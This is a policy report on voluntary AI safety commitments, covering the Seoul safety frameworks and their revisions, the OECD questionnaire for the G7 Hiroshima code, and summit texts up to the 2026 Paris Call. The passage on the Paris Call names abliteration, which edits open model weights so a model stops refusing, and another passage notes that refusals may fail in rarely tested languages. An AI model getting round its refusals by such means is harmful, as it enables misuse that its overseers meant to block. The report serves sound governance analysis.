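The eight signatories without a framework for severe risks are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, but it counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

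The UK government announced in 2024 that the companies that signed "will each publish safety frameworks", with no exception for those behind the frontier. Some of the eight companies on this list could reasonably argue that they have nothing to write about, because the commitments concern only frontier AI and they build no frontier models. But it would then be unclear why they signed.

### China's own commitments and its Seoul signatories

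Three of the eight companies are Chinese. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Zhang and colleagues point out that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies, since the other five are from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Ritchie and colleagues record that China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, so Zhipu's signature was notable in itself.

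In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate domestic document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models' safety before release, to keep testing them throughout their life, including by red teaming, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the document as focused on compliance, transparency and controllability.

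The alliance updated the text in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The new version includes a pledge to strengthen the assessment of risks from the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

These promises resemble Seoul's first commitment, on assessing risks throughout a model's life. They are less like the second and fourth, because a company can test a model continuously without deciding which result would stop its release. It is hard to establish whether the alliance borrowed from Seoul. The Chinese text came seven months later, and METR's resource list includes a Carnegie Endowment article on how the two sets of commitments mirror each other. But testing and red teaming were standard practice by then, and China's regulators had required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023. The evidence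 of copying is much weaker than for the G7 code, which reproduced whole phrases from the White House.

The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from organisations that had not signed in Seoul. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

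Chinese developers publish little about how they apply such ideas. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen developers had released results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but kept the results private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company without a framework is doing safety work privately or not at all.

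### How the thresholds and exceptions differ

The signatories that did publish interpreted the Seoul text quite differently from one another. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks have no capability thresholds, although thresholds are central to the commitments. Only six contain conditions for halting both development and deployment, and Cohere's has neither.

Companies that set thresholds for the same danger measure it against different baselines. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's first framework asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival had already released a model that gave the same help, OpenAI's model would still reach the threshold because the baseline stays in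 2021, while Meta could have argued that its model did not uniquely enable an attack.

xAI chose test scores. In its August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are much clearer than most of the other thresholds. They also show that a clear threshold can be a lax one, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass.

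Many of the frameworks contain ways around their own limits:

- OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on deployment and can accept any remaining risk. The company may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.
- Google DeepMind can treat its security for model weights as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also do so if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.
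- Anthropic's 2025 policy let the chief executive and one other officer approve interim measures when the required safeguards were not ready, provided the measures gave the same level of assurance.

Microsoft's wording was simpler. If it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment.

The Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do, but it lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", so a company can build a comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that companies that measure risk against one another could all lower their standards together, because each would add little to the risk the others had already created.

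They also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are a harsh standard for a young field, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do. A more useful comparison may be with a hypothetical framework that combines the best existing practice on each criterion, which would score 54%. Every element of that framework already exists at some company, so feasibility alone does not explain why the median score is only a third of that.

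The thresholds have sometimes changed what companies do. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It strengthened the security of the model's weights and its defences against misuse, as its policy required.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

One objection to this arrangement is that companies set their own thresholds, so a company whose model is about to cross a threshold can change it and remain in compliance. Defenders can reply that the companies made these promises in public, so everyone can see the change and ask for an explanation. The Seoul text relies on this public scrutiny, since it requires companies to explain their revisions publicly.

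Zhu examined twelve revisions at seven companies to test how visible the changes are. For each revision, Zhu looked for every commitment from the old version in the new one and recorded whether it had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to a little under half. In their 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind and Meta both strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened.

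Companies did worse at disclosing their changes. They published some account of what changed for eight of the revisions, but those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and 30% were not mentioned even in general terms. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions, so it did not publish the reasons that the Seoul text calls for.

Some of the individual changes are important:

- In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, as the Seoul definition does. The new text dropped "match or", which left out models that merely equal the best.
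- Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates", with no figure. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".
- In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative test of whether risks are acceptable.
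- Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve, and it explained the change as a way to match its regulatory obligations.

Zhu's numbers warrant some caution because language models did much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the coders agreed less about whether a company had announced a change than about its direction. Zhu also found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but that gap nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as an announcement. The figures do not prove that companies hide bad news on purpose.

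Anthropic openly made the most prominent revision. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to a unilateral pause. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, roughly meaning that a pause by one developer achieves little if its rivals carry on. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. The decision is hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul commitment, which does not exempt companies whose competitors refuse to stop.

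This case mostly supports the reply about publication. Anthropic explained the change at length, and outsiders noticed and criticised it. But the criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore the promise. Zhu also found that the explanation, though more than 14,000 words long, did not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

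Publication therefore lets readers find changes by comparing versions line by line, but only if old versions stay available, and Zhu could not retrieve three of them. Companies could make this much easier by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has done so for five revisions of its policy, though not for version 3.0, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of that policy. Zhu checked one marked-up revision in full and found that the copy showed all five substantive changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. California and the European Union now regulate how developers revise their frameworks, but neither requires a marked-up copy.

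## How the G7 code became a reporting questionnaire

The safety frameworks that companies published are hard to compare because each company chose its own headings, baselines and level of detail. For their code of conduct, the G7 governments instead had the OECD write a single set of questions about the code's eleven actions, which organisations could answer publicly. Organisations filed 25 reports under the first version of the questionnaire, and 31 under the second version between June and September 2026.

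### From the G7's request to the first reports

In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, four and a half months after the code came out, the G7 committed to finding ways to monitor its use. The G7's digital working group, under Italy's presidency, then called on the OECD to develop these methods. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the working group oversaw the drafting of a questionnaire for businesses, with support from the OECD and advice from businesses, universities, civil society groups and research institutes.

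The OECD tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions, and AI compliance and auditing firms. No organisations from France or Italy, both G7 members, took part.

The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September. It then planned to compare the draft with other AI reporting frameworks, so that organisations would not have to report the same things twice, and to shorten the text where it could. G7 members agreed on the questions at the end of the year, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

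The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and Digital Policy Alert gives 15 April as the deadline for the first reports. That month, when the code was a year and a half old, the OECD published 19 of the reports, which it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

### How one action became a set of questions

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD arranged the sections by subject, so most of the code's actions appear in more than one section. The tenth action, on technical standards, is spread over five. Only the ninth, on the world's greatest challenges, has a section to itself.

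Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but has fewer numbered questions. There are 31, and most have lettered follow-ups, which bring the total to more than 70. Many version 1 questions also combined several questions. Question 1e, for example, covered in one box risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for disclosing flaws.

The sixth action, on security controls such as protection for model weights, shows how the OECD turned the code into questions. In version 1 it became question 2g, which had five parts and a free-text answer. In version 2.0 it became questions 11 and 12, which are mostly checkboxes.

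| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity policy | How the organisation assesses risks and sets policies | Boxes for risk assessments, AI-specific threat modelling, incident response plans and other steps |
| Model weights | How it limits access and keeps the weights in a secure environment | Boxes for access by role, secure storage, special hardware, access logs and confidentiality agreements |
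| Insider threats | Whether it has a programme to detect them | Boxes for staff vetting, monitoring, training and escalation procedures |
| Reviews | How often it reviews its security measures | A box for reviewing them "regularly" |
| Vulnerabilities | What its process is for managing them | A separate question, with boxes for patches, bounties, escalation criteria and reports to regulators |
| General description | All answers are in free text | A free-text follow-up on the main security measures |

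Version 1 stays close to the older documents. Question 2g refers to an organisation's "most valuable IP and trade secrets", a phrase that goes back, through the G7 code, to the White House pledges of July 2023. Version 2.0 drops the phrase and names more measures, such as hardware security modules and pre-employment checks. This makes omissions easier to see. If a developer of powerful models leaves the box for secure storage of weights empty, readers can ask why, but they might miss the same gap in a page of free text.

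But version 2.0 also lost some precision. A proper answer to version 1 had to include how often the organisation reviewed its security, whereas "regularly" in version 2.0 could mean weekly or every three years. Version 1 also had a direct question about an insider threat programme, while in version 2.0 a company without one can simply tick the box for staff training. It can also skip the boxes in question 11 and describe its overall approach under "Other", which makes its answer about as hard to compare as a version 1 answer.

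### What version 2.0 changed

The organisations that reported in 2025 had asked for many of the changes. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, they wanted structured answers, clearer guidance, modules for different roles and yearly updates to reflect new risks. The OECD tested a new draft in early 2026 with organisations from seven countries and launched version 2.0 on 28 May.

Organisations now begin by stating their role or roles. Model developers design and train AI models, application developers build products on top of models, and deployers put those products to use. Labels next to each question show which roles it is meant for.

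The routes overlap heavily, with about two thirds of the 31 numbered questions recommended for all three roles. Deployers, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot, can skip nine questions, including those on test environments, copyright and rewards for reporting flaws. Only the question on sources of training data is meant for model developers alone.

The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which it defines as systems that act with some autonomy and use tools to reach goals. Question 14 covers whether an organisation builds or uses agents and, if so, how it controls them. The options include limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. Respondents can also select "Not currently implemented", an unusual option for this form. Other questions have new boxes on agents, such as assessing the risks when several agents interact and being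 able to interrupt an agent partway through a task.

Another addition is an optional, unnumbered request at the end of the transparency section to estimate the staff time and annual expenses of "conducting compliance activities". The OECD doesn't define compliance activities, so one organisation might count only the hours it spent on the questionnaire, while another might count its whole legal department. Unless the OECD defines the term, the answers will be hard to add together.

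### The other texts named in the form

Version 1 had no question about risk thresholds. Its first question mentioned "unreasonable risks" only as an example of a type of risk an organisation might define. In version 2.0, Question 1A is entirely about thresholds and cites the Seoul commitments. The OECD also invites organisations to give examples of intolerable risk and to explain how their safeguards increase with a model's capabilities. Both points are close to what the companies promised in Seoul.

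Organisations without formal thresholds can instead describe the policies or decision criteria they use. This makes sense for a small deployer, but it also suits Seoul signatories that never published a framework. One of them, Mistral AI, has pledged to report under version 2.0 and could answer Question 1A in full without setting the thresholds it promised in 2024.

The OECD also left out the strongest part of the Seoul text. It does not ask organisations whether they would stop developing a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Question 2A comes closest, covering who decides on deployment and which safeguards must be in place first.

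Two of the commitments made at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 appeared in the questionnaire within about three months. Question 2 has a box for testing models in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, and question 20 is about publishing statistics on AI use. A note to each question identifies the New Delhi commitment behind it.

The EU's Code of Practice has a smaller place in the questionnaire. It appears among several examples of outside guidance in question 1 and as a box in question 5A, next to ISO technical standards and the US risk management framework from NIST. Question 5A covers both using such documents and contributing to them, so a tick could mean that a company follows the EU code or only that it helped draft it. The same list includes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that governments sign.

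### Who reported, and how many

Official sources give several different totals for the first version, mostly because they were counting at different times:

- **19** organisations were in the first batch, in April 2025. The OECD's list of them has 20 entries because Rakuten appears twice.
- **20** had reported by June 2025. The OECD used these reports for its analysis, which came out in September.
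- **24** had reported by late November 2025, when Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted them for a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)
- **25** were on the Japanese ministry's list on 1 May 2026. The only name on it that Bogen and colleagues did not have is Infosys, the Indian IT company.

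The OECD has since written that its 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports. This must be a mistake, since the abstract gives the number of reports as 20, and there were still only 24 two months after the analysis came out.

When the questionnaire opened, 13 companies had committed to report. All of them did, although Amazon missed the first batch. The Seoul signatories have a worse record, since eight of them never published a framework, but answering questions about existing practices is much easier than writing a policy on when to halt a model.

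Nine of the 25 organisations that reported under version 1 were Japanese and seven were American. The 25 included telecoms companies, a German advisory firm with fewer than ten employees, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Only five of the 20 Seoul signatories reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those that did not included Meta, xAI, Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI.

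Some of the missing companies were ineligible. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues found that this rule excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments formally support the Hiroshima Process. One is the United Arab Emirates, where two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based. The rule probably excludes Chinese developers too. It does not explain why Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not take part, since all three are American.

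Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that advised on the questionnaire's development submitted a report.

Many of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges for version 2.0 are French, which is unsurprising for a launch in Paris under France's G7 presidency. The list also includes Cohere, Mistral AI, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not on it, although Google and Anthropic both answered version 1. A company can report without having pledged to, so those not on the list may still take part.

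The Japanese ministry counted 57 pledges in May, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September. At least 26 of the organisations that pledged had therefore not reported by the end of that period. They still have time to be included in the OECD's next analysis, because the OECD now plans to use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 instead of the original cut-off of 1 September 2026.

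### What the OECD found in the answers

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), analyses the first 20 reports. Ten of the main findings appear in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Large technology companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while smaller organisations paid more attention to risks in their own sectors. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

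Companies that sell to the public often published documents about what their models can and cannot do, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave this information to clients through contracts. Practices for disclosing training data were inconsistent. Organisations commonly worked with governments and universities on AI risks, but less often with civil society groups.

The finding on AI-generated content is the most relevant to the older pledges. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with an AI system, but only some of the larger companies were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures or similar tools, and adoption remained limited. Companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop such tools for audio and visual content. The result suggests that the practice had not spread far beyond those signatories in almost two years, but it does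 not show that they broke their promise, because many of the organisations in the sample were not signatories.

When it announced the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". This overstates the evidence. The reports establish only that 20 organisations, all of which had volunteered to report, described such steps.

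The first results from version 2.0 are narrower and more useful. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported by September 2026 build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Sixteen described how they include agents in risk management throughout a system's life. Only eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model.

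The last figure matters because much of the danger from an agent depends on what it can access. The same model can do far more damage with a company's payment system than with a search engine. One business with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks what each AI tool "could do without human action", so large companies cannot easily argue that such an assessment is too burdensome.

Six organisations that build or use agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks. The OECD would have struggled to produce this figure from version 1, which had no question on agents and left organisations to decide what to mention.

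### What participants say they gained

Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had brought unexpected internal benefits. To fill in the form, technical, legal and executive teams had to talk to one another, agree on terms and work out who was responsible for what. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard much the same when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. They found that many companies valued this preparation as much as the published report, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

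The interviews also show that companies were writing for different readers. Some wanted to show governments that they followed international norms or were ready for future regulation. Others wrote for business clients, who need to know which company is responsible if something goes wrong, or for the public, including students looking for jobs. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce presents the reports as a way to compete.

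These accounts are plausible, but they come from organisations that chose to take part, and most of the companies interviewed in Tokyo were Japanese. A company that found the exercise pointless would have had little reason to report or give an interview. The benefit of better coordination is also indirect. It may, for example, help a company notice that nobody is responsible for handling incidents, but this does not make a model safer until someone acts on the problem.

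### How much the answers can prove

Each organisation writes its own answers. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD also states that listing an organisation neither endorses it nor certifies that it complies with the code.

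The OECD may remove an organisation from its website for giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that does not match its report. But OECD staff do not check the answers, so a journalist, employee or customer would usually have to discover the problem first. The rules also require a new report at least every 12 months, but when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it only "invited" organisations to update theirs annually.

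Even an accurate answer may reveal little. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available in late 2025 and found most answers general and hard to verify. Organisations described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later change or delete.

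Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. If these ties influenced the study, they probably softened its criticism.

A report's length is a poor guide to its content. Bogen and colleagues list reports of 9 to 60 pages, the longest from Microsoft. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic's report had 10 pages, four fewer than the preparatory school's, but Anthropic had already published a long safety policy elsewhere, so the short report does not mean that it did less. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detailed answers and rely instead on their own published documents.

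The companies also answered from different perspectives, partly because the OECD had not told them which to take. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote mostly as developers and six as deployers. The role labels in version 2.0 should reduce these differences.

Tick-boxes only partly solve the problem of vague answers. A company can tick "internal red teaming" whether two employees spent an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot or it spent months on tests with specialists in biology and hacking. In version 1, the OECD asked each organisation to describe how it tests its systems. Version 2.0 has no free-text field for this, although organisations can cover it in their answers to broader questions about deployment and risk management.

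Some of the questionnaire's boxes don't describe safeguards. An organisation can tick that it consults or retains an intellectual property lawyer as a measure to "promote lawful data use" in AI training. It can also tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, which reads more like a legal argument about copyright than a precaution.

One remedy would be for outsiders to score the reports, as researchers have done with the Seoul frameworks. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage reporting. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would score below one that hides it, and both can leave a voluntary scheme. But companies with weak practices also have an obvious reason to avoid comparison. Bogen and colleagues proposed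 a milder step, in which organisations would state in their reports whether an independent auditor had checked any part of them, who the auditor was and what the auditor found.

### The case for asking anyway

The OECD mainly argues that comparable public answers build trust and help good practices spread. Before the questionnaire, an organisation that wanted to know how others handled AI incidents had to search through policies in many different formats. Now it can read their answers to the same question side by side. Version 2.0 combines tick boxes with free text, so readers can see how many organisations report a practice and how each one carries it out.

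The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* adds that voluntary reporting can adapt to new technology more easily than binding rules. The OECD added the questions on agents about 15 months after version 1 opened, which supports this claim. Speed is less of an advantage where the questions are weak, but it also lets the OECD fix them quickly.

The questionnaire also fixed a defect in the G7 code, which had no signatories when it came out. To appear on the OECD's list, an organisation must both commit to the code and complete the form, so the code now has named adherents, each with a public statement that it has attested is accurate. If a company reports that it restricts access to its model weights and a leak later shows that it did not, critics can point to a particular answer, a modest form of accountability that the code alone did not allow.

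How much this achieves depends on whether anyone reads the answers. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people, many of them researchers, and about half knew of the framework but not in detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels for people interested in the field, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower. The Japanese ministry's June 2026 guide is for the organisations writing reports. It explains the purpose of each question and collects common elements from earlier answers, which should help newcomers but could also make reports sound alike even when the organisations' practices differ.

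The ministry warns that the questions and the form of the answers changed between the two versions, so a company's 2025 report is hard to compare directly with its 2026 one. Readers will have to wait until 2027 for the first reliable comparison showing whether a company has improved, and that will be possible only if organisations answer version 2.0 again and the OECD keeps the questions mostly the same.

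## What the summits and declarations of 2025 and 2026 kept, added and dropped

While the OECD built and revised its questionnaire, governments kept holding summits, and nearly every host wanted a new text to announce at the end. The most detailed is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026. It cites the Seoul commitments by name but leaves out their central promise, that companies will set risk thresholds and halt if they cannot stay below them.

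### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris was the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, but the statement governments signed there was mostly about other subjects. Its priorities included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and "sustainable for people and the planet", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the signatories also wanted "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" on governance and more shared knowledge about AI's effects on jobs.

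The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there. It doesn't extend those commitments or include any new requests to companies. It also contains no shared risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had aimed to have proposals for them ready by then.

About 60 signatories backed the statement, including China, India, Japan and Canada. Britain and the United States refused to sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported a spokesperson as saying the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative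 industry just as it's taking off".

Tougher language on security might have won Britain's signature, but Vance's speech suggests that it would have made an American signature even less likely. Britain did not object to summit texts in general, since its spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the statement, and it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

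### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit a year later, with official delegations from more than 80 countries. The final declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, including one on democratising access to AI resources. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

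Companies made their own pledge in New Delhi, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to evaluate their models in more languages and cultural contexts. Neither promise has a close counterpart in the White House or Seoul texts.

Usage statistics can help governments study how AI affects jobs, which they otherwise have to estimate from surveys. Multilingual testing also matters for safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer rarely tests.

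Despite the word "frontier" in their title, the commitments have little to do with the severe risks that the Seoul text addressed. A company can publish usage statistics and test its model in many languages without deciding which test results would stop a release. The promise on statistics was also easy for some developers to make, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 of how people use their models.

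### Evian, June 2026

France hosted the 2026 G7 leaders' summit in Evian from 15 to 17 June. On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. AI founders and chief executives had never joined such a session before, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. The lunch lasted about 110 minutes, and twelve companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

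Much of the discussion was about who could use the best models. On 12 June, three days before the summit opened, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. This showed the other G7 members that the US government could cut off tools their economies were starting to rely on. Bitter points out that the guest list included a leading AI company from every G7 country and one from India, which suggests that the hosts didn't want to deal only with the American laboratories.

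The leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and to have the G7's group of cyber experts share more information about frontier models. These are commitments by governments, and the wording Bitter quotes contains no promise by any company. The older G7 work came up mainly through Japan. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said at the lunch that Japan had led international discussions through the Hiroshima Process. She also said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit.

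The lunch mattered mostly because its two main subjects, common evaluation standards and access to models, reappeared five months later in the Paris Call.

### What the Paris Call builds on

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together around 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. It was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The participants included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

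The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's copy of the text, names five earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork":

- the Hiroshima Process
- the Seoul commitments
- the Evian meeting
- a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026
- a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

The last of these is probably the appeal for stronger human supervision of advanced AI that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September. France did not sign that appeal, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, yet the French hosts seem to have credited it.

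The list omits the White House pledges of 2023, the New Delhi commitments, the accord that six companies had signed with the US government six weeks earlier, and even France's own summit of February 2025.

### What the signatories promised

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, contains the full text. It has three parts.

The first is a plan for a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". It mainly covers loss of control over increasingly autonomous models and misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress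 test results. The text does not assign anyone to build it.

The second part is about responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model. They also commit to working on a governance structure with independent oversight. Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

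The third part is about incidents. Governments promise confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The signatories "commit" to some of these things and "recognize" or "acknowledge" others. The part on incidents opens with a commitment to information sharing, but the details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, which a company could do while keeping an incident to itself. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

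The promise of outside evaluation is heavily qualified too. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently gives outsiders very little access could argue that it doesn't need to change anything.

The strictest wording in the Call is a commitment to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The commitment applies only where such standards exist.

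The table compares the Call with the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None |
| Halting | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | A way to pause or shut down a model, but no rule on when to use it |
| Outside evaluation | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Support independent evaluators, with several qualifications |
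| Publication | Each company publishes how it carries out the commitments | Adds a standard format for results and a shared repository |
| Internal governance | Roles, responsibilities and resources | Adds independent oversight and reporting lines that protect researchers |
| Incidents | No numbered commitment | Signatories see value in shared classification and timely alerts |
| Removal of safeguards | No numbered commitment | Developers acknowledge the risk |
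| Whistleblowers | No numbered commitment | Governments offer confidential channels |

The Call improves on Seoul in several ways. Supporting an evaluator, even with qualifications, goes further than Seoul's commitment to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". A standard format would make frameworks easier to compare than the Seoul ones were. The shutdown mechanisms also have to work during training and internal use, which matters because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. The White House promise on red teaming applied only to public releases.

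The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it can't apply to copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish model weights. The Call deals with downloaded copies separately, in a passage on the removal of safeguards. One method it names is abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Developers acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't promise any particular measure.

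Under the Call, a company needs a working mechanism for halting, but it does not have to repeat the promise to halt that companies made in Seoul. Each company can decide for itself whether any risk is ever serious enough to use the mechanism.

### The criticism, and what its defenders could answer

Stanciuc reported CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks enforcement power, and also noted the absence of shared risk limits. In Technomedia's post *Appel de Paris* (2026), the journalist Philippe Rioux adds that the Call sets no timetable or sanctions and doesn't settle how outside experts would get access. He suggests judging the Call by what happens when an independent test finds a danger just before a launch. Someone would then need the power to make the developer wait, but the Call gives nobody that power.

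The lack of deadlines is the more surprising gap. The signatories wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but set no dates for them, even though the Seoul deadline had prompted a rush of frameworks.

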